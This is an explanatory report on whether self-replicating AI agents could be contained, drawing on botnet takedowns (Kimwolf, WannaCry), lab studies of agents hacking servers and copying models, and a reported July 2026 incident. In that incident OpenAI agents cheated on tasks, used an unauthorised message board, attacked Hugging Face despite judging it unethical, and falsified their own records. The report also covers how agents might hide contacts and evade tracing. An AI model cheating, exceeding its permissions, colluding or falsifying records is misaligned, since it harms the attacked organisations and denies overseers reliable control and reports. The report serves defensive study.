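Kimwolf infects cheap Android television boxes and uses them to flood websites with traffic (distributed denial of service, or DDoS). Its operators also rent out the boxes' internet connections as "residential proxies", which make a customer's traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. Kimwolf grew out of an older botnet, Aisuru, which may itself have grown partly because of a successful takedown. Just after US authorities dismantled a third botnet, RapperBot, the number of machines reporting to Aisuru rose within days from about 50,000 to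 nearly 200,000 a day, according to Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru*. The timing doesn't prove that Aisuru took over RapperBot's machines. But such botnets compete for the same devices, so removing one without fixing the devices leaves more for the others, much as treatment left more hosts for the malaria parasites that tests missed.

In October 2025 Kimwolf reached about 800,000 machines. *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Lumen's researchers blocked traffic to its command servers as soon as they identified them. By January they had blocked more than 550 Aisuru and Kimwolf servers, or four or five a day. Each time, the operators had replacements running within hours, and Kimwolf grew to more than two million devices over the same months. *Who Benefited from the Aisuru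 and Kimwolf Botnets?* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026) explains part of this growth. Kimwolf targeted proxy software that came factory-installed on more than a thousand models of television box, which gave the operators a huge supply of similar, badly protected machines.

Defenders disrupted Kimwolf's domains twice in December 2025. Its developers then redesigned the botnet, which Unit 42's *Kimwolf v7* describes as a direct response to the takedowns. Older versions found their command server through an ordinary domain name, which a registrar can hand over to the police. The new version looks up the address in a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger with copies on thousands of computers, and falls back on the anonymity network Tor. Unit 42 traced 22 related servers that appeared between 18 December and 31 January. It found the new version on 3 February, so the redesign was in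 use within about two months.

The largest police action came on 19 March 2026, when authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, which together controlled more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of running Kimwolf. Investigators had connected him to the botnet through IP addresses, account details, payments and messages, and KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026) notes that he had done little to separate his online identities.

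Authorities disrupted one version of the Kimwolf botnet in March, but a replacement already existed (Bada 2026, *Boîtiers Android TV*), and it was still active in August. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that it is unclear whether the original developers or someone else made the new version. Both possibilities are bad for a strategy that depends on arrests, because either the arrest missed someone who mattered or others can carry on without the person arrested.

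The redesign has weaknesses. Defenders can read the public ledger too, so they can learn a new command server's address as soon as it appears there. They still have to get the server shut down, and the 22 that Unit 42 found were all on one network in Saint Petersburg, beyond the practical reach of American or European courts. Network owners also have a new sign of infection to look for, because a television box normally has little reason to query Ethereum.

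Attack traffic suggests that Kimwolf and its relatives were weaker by the autumn. Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the third quarter, down from 805 in the second, and links the fall to the police action against the four botnets. That link is less certain because all 805 second-quarter attacks came after the March seizure. The arrest in May may have mattered more, or operators may have changed tactics. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026) reports that very large attacks in the first half of the year were up 1,286% on the year before, and that much of the growth came from operators associated with these botnets and their successors.

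The television boxes are still useful to criminals. In November, The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026) reported another botnet on such devices, with an estimated 100,000 or more active each day.

### The switch that stopped WannaCry

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, is a rare case in which defenders stopped the spread itself by controlling a single web address. In May 2017, each new copy first tried to contact an address that nobody had registered, and shut down if it got an answer. A security researcher noticed the address and registered it, mainly to count infected machines. After that, copies that could reach the address shut down before encrypting anything or spreading further.

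Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, call this an accidental kill switch and say it halted the attack after seven hours. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage. Worst-case versions of WannaCry and of NotPetya, a destructive worm released the next month, could plausibly have caused around $100 billion in damage.

In the model, the switch stopped every copy that could reach the address from infecting more machines. If a share r of new copies can reach it, Rc falls to R0(1 − r). At an R0 of 2.5, a share of 60% is enough to bring Rc down to 1. If each infected machine infects 16 others, as the two-factor model implied for Code Red at first, the share has to be 94%. Some company networks blocked WannaCry from contacting the address, so copies there kept spreading.

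Defenders can't count on similar luck against an agent that responds to them. The switch worked because copies already running could not detect that the check would now stop them. Altered copies without a working check circulated later, but by then many owners had installed the update that fixed the weakness WannaCry used.

### What decided the outcomes

| Case | How machines received orders | Operator | What followed |
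|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Domain names, later also other infected machines | Never identified | No major attack, but millions of machines infected two years later |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Other infected machines, with domain names as a fallback | Charged but not caught | A much smaller successor within six weeks |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Operators' servers | Enough people still free to rebuild | Back after ten months |
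| StealC, June 2026 | Separate servers for each customer | No arrests announced | Rebuilt and hit again within five months |
| Kimwolf, March 2026 | Domain names, then a blockchain | Alleged operator arrested in May | Redesigned version already in use |

These five cases don't give a success rate, because journalists and researchers pay most attention to large botnets and dramatic returns. Researchers have measured the effect of police action on a related market, services that carry out DDoS attacks for a fee. Expansión's *Así funcionan los torneos de ciberdelincuentes por reputación, dinero y clientes* (2026) cites a 2025 study from four universities, including Cambridge and Edinburgh, of an international police operation that began in December 2022. The operation's first phase cut the worldwide volume of attacks by 20% to 40%, but the effect lasted about six weeks at most.

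The success of botnet takedowns seems to have depended less on arrests or on whether the botnet had a central control channel than on whether defenders took every channel at the same time. When they left one open, or gave the operators time to prepare another, the operators could keep or regain contact with their machines. GameOver Zeus never recovered after losing its decentralised channel, although its alleged leader stayed free. Kimwolf's code outlasted the arrest of its alleged operator, and StealC's operators replaced the conventional servers they lost.

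Legal reach limits how often defenders can take down botnets. US court orders have no force in Russia, and acting against Conficker required cooperation from the registries for more than a hundred top-level domains.

The most persistent problem is the supply of vulnerable machines. If owners keep a television box for four years on average and replace the same share every month, half of today's vulnerable boxes will still be in use almost three years from now, and any botnet can recruit them. Fixing the weakness a botnet spreads through has a longer-lasting effect than seizing its servers, because it lowers Rc for every successor that relies on the same weakness. This partly happened with Kimwolf, when the startup Synthient helped fix a flaw in residential proxy services that the botnet was using to spread. KrebsOnSecurity credits the researchers who worked against the botnet with slowing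 its growth dramatically.

### A replicator with no operator

A self-copying agent that took no orders would make most of these methods useless. Defenders would have no command address to redirect and no operator to arrest. Without a sinkhole's list of infected machines, they would have to find each case through its signature or its contacts, which is difficult when cases are hidden.

The lack of an operator would help defenders if the self-copying program couldn't change. In each case above where a botnet came back, people bought servers, wrote new code or found new machines. A program that can do none of this won't come back once defenders block the route it uses to infect machines. But an agent that can adapt by itself is harder to eliminate than a botnet. Police might stop a botnet from returning by catching the few people able to rebuild it, whereas any surviving copy of such an agent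 might be able to start again.

Copies that share what they learn would need a way to find and recognise one another, and defenders can exploit that. Investigators joined StealC's network by imitating an infected machine, and GameOver Zeus's machines accepted false entries in their lists of other infected machines. Copies that never communicate avoid this risk, but each has to discover for itself which defences have changed.

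An agent may also depend on businesses even if nobody commands it. If it rents servers, the hosting company can close its account, or police can close the host, as they did with StealC's. If it pays for anything, courts can freeze the money, and the payments leave records like those that helped investigators identify Kimwolf's alleged operator. If it uses a commercial AI model, as PROMPTFLUX and CLOSEDQUORUM were built to do, the provider can cut off its access.

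An agent could avoid all three by running a freely available model on stolen machines, but this would greatly limit where it could run. A cheap television box, for example, can't run a capable model. If only one in four of the machines it would otherwise infect could run one, an R0 of 2.5 would fall to about 0.6 and the outbreak would die out on its own. The agent could instead use a few powerful machines to run the model for many weak ones, but those few would be a central channel that defenders could search for, as they do for a botnet's command servers.

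## What have AI agents that spread been seen to do?

In 2026, three research teams built AI agents that break into other machines and set up working copies of a model there. All three agents spread only among test machines that the researchers had made easy to enter. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's servers. None of them copied itself, but the number taking part grew as agents that were already running joined the others.

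Copying an AI agent requires more than copying a worm like Slammer, which was a few hundred bytes long. The new machine needs the model's weights (the numbers that training produced, usually many gigabytes), software to run the model, and a harness, the program that lets the model issue commands and read the results.

### From server to server

Palisade Research, a group that studies how AI systems could escape human control, told agents to break into a server and install a working model on it (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Each agent had to find a flaw in the server's web application, use it to get login details, transfer the model and start it. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

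| Model | What it copied | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

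The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in less than a year, but Qwen's lower rate matters more for an outbreak. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, which anyone can download. Any copy that Opus 4.6 made would therefore have to continue at Qwen's rate.

If a copy tries n servers and each attempt succeeds with probability s, it makes ns further copies on average, and an outbreak can grow only if that number is above 1. A copy that refuses counts as a case that infects nobody. With refusals included, a Qwen3.6-27B copy would have to try at least four servers to exceed 1, and a Qwen3.5-122B copy at least 14. Refusals are a weak safeguard because they depended on how the researchers worded the request, and anyone with the weights can remove them with further training.

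Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could attack new targets. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada, and within 2 hours and 41 minutes it had copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. At a success rate of 33% per step, only one chain in 27 would complete all three steps, so the run shows that such a chain is possible but not that it is likely.

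The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no defensive software, and enough graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run large models) to run the copy. The researchers gave the agent the target's address and stored login details where the flaw exposed them, which real web applications rarely do. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers with suitable GPUs that an agent can reach and break into.

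If an agent got past that obstacle, tracers would struggle to keep up, because each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Even if tracers met the 11-hour target of Shenzhen's contact tracers, the agent would have time for 11 to 22 generations of copies.

### A worm that plans each attack

The University of Toronto worm mentioned earlier had a whole network to spread through, so it is closer to a real outbreak. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. Runs reached 5.1 generations on average and seven at most.

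The worm used a freely available model small enough to run on one GPU. On an infected machine with a GPU, it ran its own copy of the model. On a weaker machine, it sent its queries to an infected machine that had a GPU, so it could also spread through devices that couldn't run a model. Copies on weaker machines depend on the GPU machines, but Guan and colleagues point out that removing any single machine would not stop the worm, because several machines run the model.

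The worm examined each machine and worked out an attack for it. By reading published warnings, it also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended. Fixing one weakness would therefore have closed only one of its routes. Limiting how many others each machine may contact works well against worms that guess addresses, but it wouldn't have helped much here. The worm copied itself to 62% of the machines on the network, so the limit would have to be a single contact.

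On these averages, the worm grew from one copy to about 21 in five generations. If it grew by the same factor in each generation, its reproduction number was roughly 1.5, and defenders would have to prevent a third of new infections to end the outbreak. The true reproduction number is probably higher, because the worm was running out of machines and its last generation had little time to spread.

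But Guan and colleagues had given the machines common real-world vulnerabilities, and the worm would find fewer ways into a better-maintained network. It also had some ready-made tools for copying itself, and with them this step succeeded 88% of the time, according to Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI. The researchers gave the worm no instructions or tools for covering its tracks or reducing its traffic, because they didn't want to build something useful to criminals.

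### Television boxes

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked whether a worm could spread without powerful machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from replicating on devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android television boxes.

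The team tested the hardware first. According to Scripps News, it bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and ran one model across them, with each doing a small part of the work. According to *Claude团队又搞事*, from the Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻, the model had 26 billion parameters and ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second.

A copy that needs 15 boxes at once is fragile. If it keeps no spares and defenders isolate 5% of all infected boxes at random, it has a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) of keeping all 15. If they isolate 10%, the chance is 21%. A copy could keep spares, but then the same number of boxes would support fewer copies.

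Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a model could set up another model on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine hardware types. Setup took a smaller model 28 to 51 hours and a larger one 71 to 150 hours, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. When the 9-billion-parameter model passed notes from one generation to the next, its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Such notes are a form of inherited adaptation, but they come from trial and error within the outbreak, unlike the chlamydia variant's missing DNA.

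Only one model, GLM-5.2, reliably completed the full cycle of finding a device, copying a model onto it, starting that model and repeating the process. On a closed network of eight simulated Android devices, it reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The devices had no password protection, so the agent hardly had to break in.

According to 华尔街见闻, GLM-5.2 spread a separate model with 8 billion parameters, not itself. This weakens the result considerably, because a replicator's copies must be able to make copies themselves, and Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters still make mistakes when they have to put all the steps together. GLM-5.2 could manage the spread but would be far too large for a television box, while the model that could fit on small devices had not been shown to spread by itself. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach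 GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

They expect infections to take days to double. If infections doubled every three days, an outbreak would grow about tenfold in ten days and take about nine weeks to grow from one device to two million, the number that the Kimwolf botnet reached. Human tracers could keep up with an outbreak that slow, but only if they knew which devices were infected.

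### What kinds of evasion the experiments tested

| | Hiding contacts | Changing signs | Staying quiet | Aiming at gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues | Not tested | Copies differed, but not in order to evade detection | Not tested | No, because researchers assigned each target |
| Guan and colleagues | Left out on purpose | Attacks varied with the target | Left out on purpose | Yes, by finding a weakness in each machine |
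| Zhou and Freeman | Not tested | Not tested | Slow, but only because of the hardware | No, because every device was open |

Nobody traced and isolated infected machines in the Palisade and Anthropic experiments, and the Toronto results come from a worm left to run for a week. The experiments therefore give some idea of R0, which is how well such agents spread when nobody responds. They don't provide an estimate of Rc or show how an agent would behave once defenders started removing its copies.

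The Palisade copies show that signatures can vary even when agents make no attempt at evasion. The agents used several methods to transfer the model and set up each copy a little differently. But every copy of Qwen3.5-122B contained the same weights, about 119 gigabytes, and files that large and constant are easy to look for, though legitimate users of Qwen have the same files.

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, thinks adaptation is harder than this suggests. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he says that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to change its signature and behaviour as some older worms do, and that Anthropic did not attempt this. He may be right about deeper changes, but the Palisade copies varied without retraining, and that variation could be enough to defeat a scanner looking for one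 set-up.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The agents in the July incident faced real defences, and they started spreading their activity without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

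Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a store of software packages that they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one agent turned part of this store into a message board. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July.

About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to find out how ExploitGym's scoring worked. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help the other agents and thought the results would be useful to all of them.

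The 90% describes these 533 agents, which had already found an unauthorised board and chosen to use it, usually because they were trying to cheat. They were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched, so the figure doesn't measure how easily agents in general can be drawn in. Growth also depended on OpenAI, which started more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. An agent could recruit only agents that were already running, so the number of participants could never exceed the number launched.

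This makes the incident easier, in principle, to contain than an outbreak of copies, because the company running the agents can stop all of them. Activity against Hugging Face had fallen by 12 July. Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall to a lack of useful results and to the end of many agents' runs. The attack lost its main coordinators when their runs ended.

Blocking the board alone might not have stopped the agents from communicating. OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the package store, but agents also used other parts of the store and outside services. Agents had left one another messages in the same store in late June, before the July board, and OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised boards during training as early as May. Defenders who close one channel may only move the traffic to another, as with botnets.

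Tracing worked well afterward because OpenAI had detailed records. The company found most of the agents by searching transcripts for the board's location, which served as a signature. After trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had written them, the investigators concluded that the agents they had identified were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. They could not fully rely on the records, however, because some agents had falsified parts of their own.

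That is far better coverage than any health service described in the earlier sections achieved, but the investigators did their work weeks after the attack. They also could not have done it without AI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They found no sign that the model had misled them but could not rule it out.

### Searching old records for cases

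Anthropic has since searched past evaluations of its own models for similar behaviour. According to a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *Fuck Everything, Says Anthropic, We Have Three Models Hacking Infrastructure*, it reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, about one per 47,000 runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems.

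In public health terms this was mass testing, because Anthropic looked at every run that met its criterion instead of following contacts from a known case. Mass testing can find cases with no link to any other, but how many it misses depends on the test, so there may have been more incidents than the three Anthropic recognised. All three involved the evaluation environment of the same outside company, Irregular, so a contact tracer would treat that environment as a possible common source and look there first for more.

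Evidence of agents communicating has also turned up outside the companies' own records. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites a reconstruction of DSEWiki's edit history that found about 18,000 posts by agents that described themselves as OpenAI systems. Some of these agents were exchanging answers and ways around restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a message board. Contacts made on a public site leave records that outsiders can examine, which helps tracers, but only if someone thinks to look there.

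### Participation as an epidemic

Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent propose that unsafe behaviour spreads among agents much like an infection. Occasionally an agent starts behaving unsafely by itself, which they call an accidental mutation. Other agents may then see its work and continue it, which is contagion. An affected agent can recover by correcting itself, or operators can isolate or reset it.

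Their formula for the reproduction number is simplest when all the agents are alike. Let λ be the rate at which an affected agent passes its work to others, γ the rate at which affected agents recover or are isolated, and q the probability that an agent receiving the work carries on with it. An affected agent then reaches d = λ/γ others on average, and

R0 = dq

If an affected agent reaches four others and q is 0.4, R0 is 1.6. Stopping affected agents in half the time would halve d and lower R0 to 0.8. As in the earlier models, the chain would then die out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases.

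Wu and colleagues wrote 20 tasks to test how readily agents continue unsafe work, in areas such as finance, medical communication and software release. They had a modified Qwen model with weakened safeguards begin each task in a harmful way, and stopped it just before the harmful action. They then gave the unfinished work to another model, presented as that model's own history, and told it to continue. For comparison, they gave each model they tested a harmless version of the task and a direct request to take the harmful action.

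In the main test of four models, harm occurred in 0% to 5% of the harmless tasks, or at most one of 20, and in 40% to 95% of the tasks where the model inherited unsafe work. The rates for inherited work were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than for direct requests, so the model with the smallest difference would have done most of the same harm if asked directly.

The low rates on harmless tasks don't show that accidental mutations are rare. Each model did each task once, and a model that caused harm in 10% of harmless tasks would still have a 12% chance of completing 20 of them without causing any. Even a much lower rate would offer little protection when a company runs many agents. If one agent in 10,000 starts behaving unsafely by itself, the chance that at least one of 20,000 does so is about 86%.

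Wu and colleagues didn't observe an epidemic or test whether an affected agent would seek out others and pass the unsafe work on. The unsafe work came from a model they had altered to produce it. Inheriting a half-finished action as its own also influences an agent more strongly than reading a stranger's message on a board. They measured only completed harmful actions, so the results can't be used to estimate λ, γ or R0, or how often agents recover.

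Researchers also examined 14 cases of publicly available evaluation set-ups to check whether agents in supposedly separate test environments could communicate. With one widely used tool's default settings, a file placed in one environment could be read from another. Disconnecting the receiving environment from the network prevented this. The test used no AI models, so it shows that a path existed, but not whether an agent would find it.

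The formula still helps explain why the OpenAI agents' board mattered so much. If each affected agent passes its work to two others, R0 stays below 1 as long as fewer than half of them carry on with it. If 500 agents read the same post, the share has to be below 0.2%. The real spread would level off quickly because each post wouldn't reach 500 new agents. Even so, training agents to resist is unlikely to get the share that low, while closing the board reduces d for all of them at once.

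### How large is the danger?

METR described the danger of self-copying agents before anyone had demonstrated one that could break into its targets. In its 2024 rogue replication scenario, it treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. Air and colleagues note that AI companies have since given replication less weight in their formal rules. Anthropic once listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards and no longer does, and OpenAI has moved it to a category that can't delay a release. Meanwhile, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a rise in models' replication ability from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute reported no spontaneous attempts to replicate.

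The best reason to worry is that copies on other people's machines have no common off switch. If copies spread faster than owners find them, shutting down the original won't stop the outbreak. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, rejects the idea that a runaway AI can't be stopped, and told Scripps News that anyone can turn off the power. That works for any one machine, but someone first has to discover that the machine is infected. Contact tracers have the same problem, and the owner of a television box may never notice the infection.

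Sceptics' best argument is that the models are so large. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins says that copying a full language model is very different from copying a small worm, because moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably attract attention. He thinks it is infeasible at present for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* reports a related objection, that such models could not get enough computing power to run independently, and says some experts accused Anthropic of exaggerating.

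This argument is convincing for the largest models but weakens as smaller ones improve. At 100 megabits per second, the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B take more than two and a half hours to transfer. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed to 5 gigabytes takes about seven minutes. Anthropic suggests that internet providers could look for downloads of several gigabytes to television boxes. But streaming video to these boxes can use that much data in an evening, so providers would also have to check where the data came from.

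Computing power is a more lasting limit. According to Centrum.cz, Anthropic estimates that a network the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of a model, with combined computing power equal to at most about 40 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Renting 40 H100s would cost $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. An agent on two million television boxes would be hard to remove but not very powerful, unless it used them to reach better machines.

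An agent also needs a way to break into other devices. In GovAI's *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, cited earlier, Halstead and Righetti identify this as the main bottleneck for the most damaging AI-enabled worms. Such a worm would need attacks that work on widely used software, give it extensive control and require no action by the user. Bailey similarly argues that even misbehaving agents will struggle against well-protected devices, and calls the break-in step in Anthropic's experiment trivial.

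The July attack and Anthropic's three incidents make this less reassuring, since in each, AI agents got into a real organisation's systems. But those agents didn't copy themselves, and the agents that copied models in the laboratory had much easier targets. No one has publicly shown an agent that both gets into a real organisation's systems and copies itself. Anthropic says it has not yet seen a full rogue replicator. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry seriously around the summer of 2027, somewhat later than Anthropic expects.

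Bailey doubts that a real AI botnet would copy a whole model to every machine, and thinks it would more likely install a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. The weaker machines in the Toronto experiment worked in a similar way. This design would avoid most of the problems caused by a model's size, but it would also give defenders a channel to attack, as ordinary botnets do.

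## Which containment measures hold up when tracing fails?

Many containment measures work only after defenders have detected the agent. Tracers need a known case to start from, a scanner needs a signature, and defenders have to know that a machine is infected before they can block it. Other measures change the machines and connections the agent would use, so they work even if nobody has noticed it. For example, a software update that closes a weakness keeps out worms that rely on it, including ones nobody has discovered yet.

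Detecting the agent also takes time. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI's agents were in Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July.

### Choosing by the worst case

Suppose defenders in the baseline example, where R0 is 2.5, can afford one of two measures. They can isolate cases and trace 80% of new infections, which gives an Rc of 0.75. Or they can secure 70% of vulnerable hosts in advance and do no tracing or isolation at all. Only 30% of the agent's infections then succeed, so Rc is 2.5 × 0.3, which is also 0.75. The two are equally good against a passive agent, but evasion affects them very differently:

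| Measure | No evasion | Agent hides every contact | Agent hides every case too | Agent finds new ways into half of the secured hosts | Agent does all of this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing 80% of infections | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Securing 70% of hosts | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Both | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 1.6 |

When the agent hides its contacts, tracers can only isolate cases late, as they show signs, and if it hides the cases too, tracers can do nothing. Securing hosts doesn't depend on detecting cases, so it works equally well when the agent hides. But if the agent finds new ways into half of the secured hosts, only 35% of all hosts remain closed to it, and Rc rises to 2.5 × 0.65, or about 1.6.

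Defenders who don't know what the agent will do can work out which evasion would weaken each measure most, then choose the measure with the best worst case. Here they would secure hosts, because that keeps the worst-case reproduction number at 1.6 rather than 2.5. Securing hosts still wouldn't reliably contain the outbreak. If the number of new infections from each host follows a geometric distribution, five introductions would all die out 9% of the time, compared with 1% if tracing failed completely.

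Using both measures keeps Rc below 1 as long as the agent manages only one of these evasions. If it manages all of them, tracing adds nothing and Rc is 1.6 again. The result therefore depends heavily on how many evasions defenders think an agent can combine, and also on the assumed figure of one half. Securing 70% of hosts fails if the agent can enter more than one in seven of the secured hosts, and a new attack that worked on every host would make the measure worthless.

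Worst-case estimation leaves out how much spread the agent gives up by evading, which can be a lot, since the quiet machines in the model of spread and stealth infected no others. It also assumes that the agent knows which defence it faces and makes no mistakes. Real attackers make mistakes, as Witty's author and Kimwolf's alleged operator did.

Leaving these out can lead to a bad choice. Suppose defenders could secure only 50% of hosts. Rc would be 1.25 against a passive agent and about 1.9 against one that found new ways into half of the secured hosts. Defenders following the worst-case rule would still choose this over tracing, because 1.9 is below 2.5. Yet securing half the hosts would contain neither agent, while tracing would contain the passive one. If most agents in circulation don't try to hide, as Google found of the AI attack tools it studied, tracing is the better choice.

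### Measures that limit reach

To contain an agent with an R0 of 2.5 by patching alone, owners have to fix 60% of vulnerable hosts before it reaches them. This is harder when the agent has several attacks, like the University of Toronto worm, because a host is secure only if its owner has fixed every weakness the agent can use. If owners fix each of five weaknesses on 90% of hosts, and the fixes are independent of each other, only 59% of hosts have all five. In practice, owners who fix one weakness probably fix the others too. That raises the share of secure hosts above 59%, but it concentrates the insecure ones in neglected networks, which helps an agent that targets unpatched hosts.

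Dividing a network into zones can contain an outbreak even if every machine has a weakness. Suppose the agent takes over every machine in any zone it enters, and each infected machine goes on to infect an average of 0.01 machines in other zones. With 50 machines to a zone, each infected zone leads to 0.5 others, and an outbreak reaches two zones on average. With 500 machines to a zone, each leads to five others. But people have good reasons to connect across zones, and the agent can use any connection that they can. If it concentrated on those connections and tripled the 0.01, each zone of 50 machines would lead to 1.5 others, which is too many to contain the outbreak.

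Fixed limits on how many addresses a machine may contact fail when an agent chooses its targets well, but a limit on the number of copies doesn't have this problem. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) models an AI agent that can start other agents with the same tools. Each agent tries to start b others, and the software that runs it approves each request with probability p. Each agent therefore starts bp others on average, and the population is certain to die out if p is at most 1/b. If each agent makes eight requests, the maximum approval rate that guarantees this is 12.5%.

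Takashita simulated these outbreaks and counted a population as escaped if it reached 100,000 agents. With eight requests per agent, no population escaped when each agent produced an average of 0.9 new agents, and 21% did at an average of 1.1. At an average of 2, 90% escaped without a cap, but none escaped when total activations were capped at 4,096. That last result is guaranteed, since 4,096 activations can't produce 100,000 agents. A cap is still useful because it works without anyone having to judge whether a particular request is reasonable.

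Refusing requests improves the odds of containment even above the threshold, though Takashita is right that it is insufficient if the aim is certainty. In the same simulations, the share of populations that escaped fell from 97% to 21% when the average was lowered from 3 to 1.1. Once the agents reach the cap, it stops useful work as well. It also counts only agents that the operator runs, so copies on stolen machines don't count toward it.

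For copies outside the operator's control, the nearest equivalent is to restrict the computing power and accounts they need. If every new copy had to rent a server, and hosting companies turned away 70% of these customers, Rc would fall to 0.75, as it does when defenders secure 70% of hosts. An agent could get around this by stealing accounts or machines. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that governments strengthen the protection of model weights. An agent that can't access its own weights has to install another model, which may be worse at spreading, as Qwen was in the Palisade experiment.

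None of these measures depends on who is behind an attack. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that infrastructure able to withstand a hostile AI would also withstand one that obeyed a criminal or a rogue state.

### Containing a system by what it could reach

To limit an agent's reach, defenders have to know which paths are open to it. Takashita argues that they should count every path that exists, whether or not anyone has seen the agent use it. Defenders usually rely instead on what they have observed, such as where traffic flows or what a program has done so far.

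He tested this first on a simulated network of 16,384 machines. Each machine had 14 possible links, but only one was active at a time, and all the machines switched to their next link together at every step. An infection starting from one machine reached 99% of the network in 14 steps, compared with 11 when all the links were always active.

To permanently separate the two halves of this network, a defender would have to block 8,192 links. Those links are active in only one step out of 14, so a defender who inspects the network at a random moment sees none of them 93% of the time. When Takashita added a ring of permanent links, the defender typically saw two crossing links and needed to block 8,194. He considers this worse because the defender will block the two visible links and feel safe, whereas seeing none might have led them to distrust the instrument.

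The chance of containment rises only in proportion to how long the defender watches. A defender who watched seven of the 14 steps and blocked every crossing link they saw contained the infection about half the time. A defender who knew the schedule needed to block links only while they were active, an average of 585 at a time. But if that defender's clock was one step late, the infection always got through.

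The internet changes far less than this. Takashita also examined monthly records, from September 2024 to September 2026, of how the networks that make up the internet connect to one another. Isolating a region over those two years would have meant cutting 1.5 to 1.6 times as many links as a typical snapshot showed. A snapshot of the internet is therefore roughly right, and the enormous gap appears only in networks designed to rotate their links, such as those in some optical data centres.

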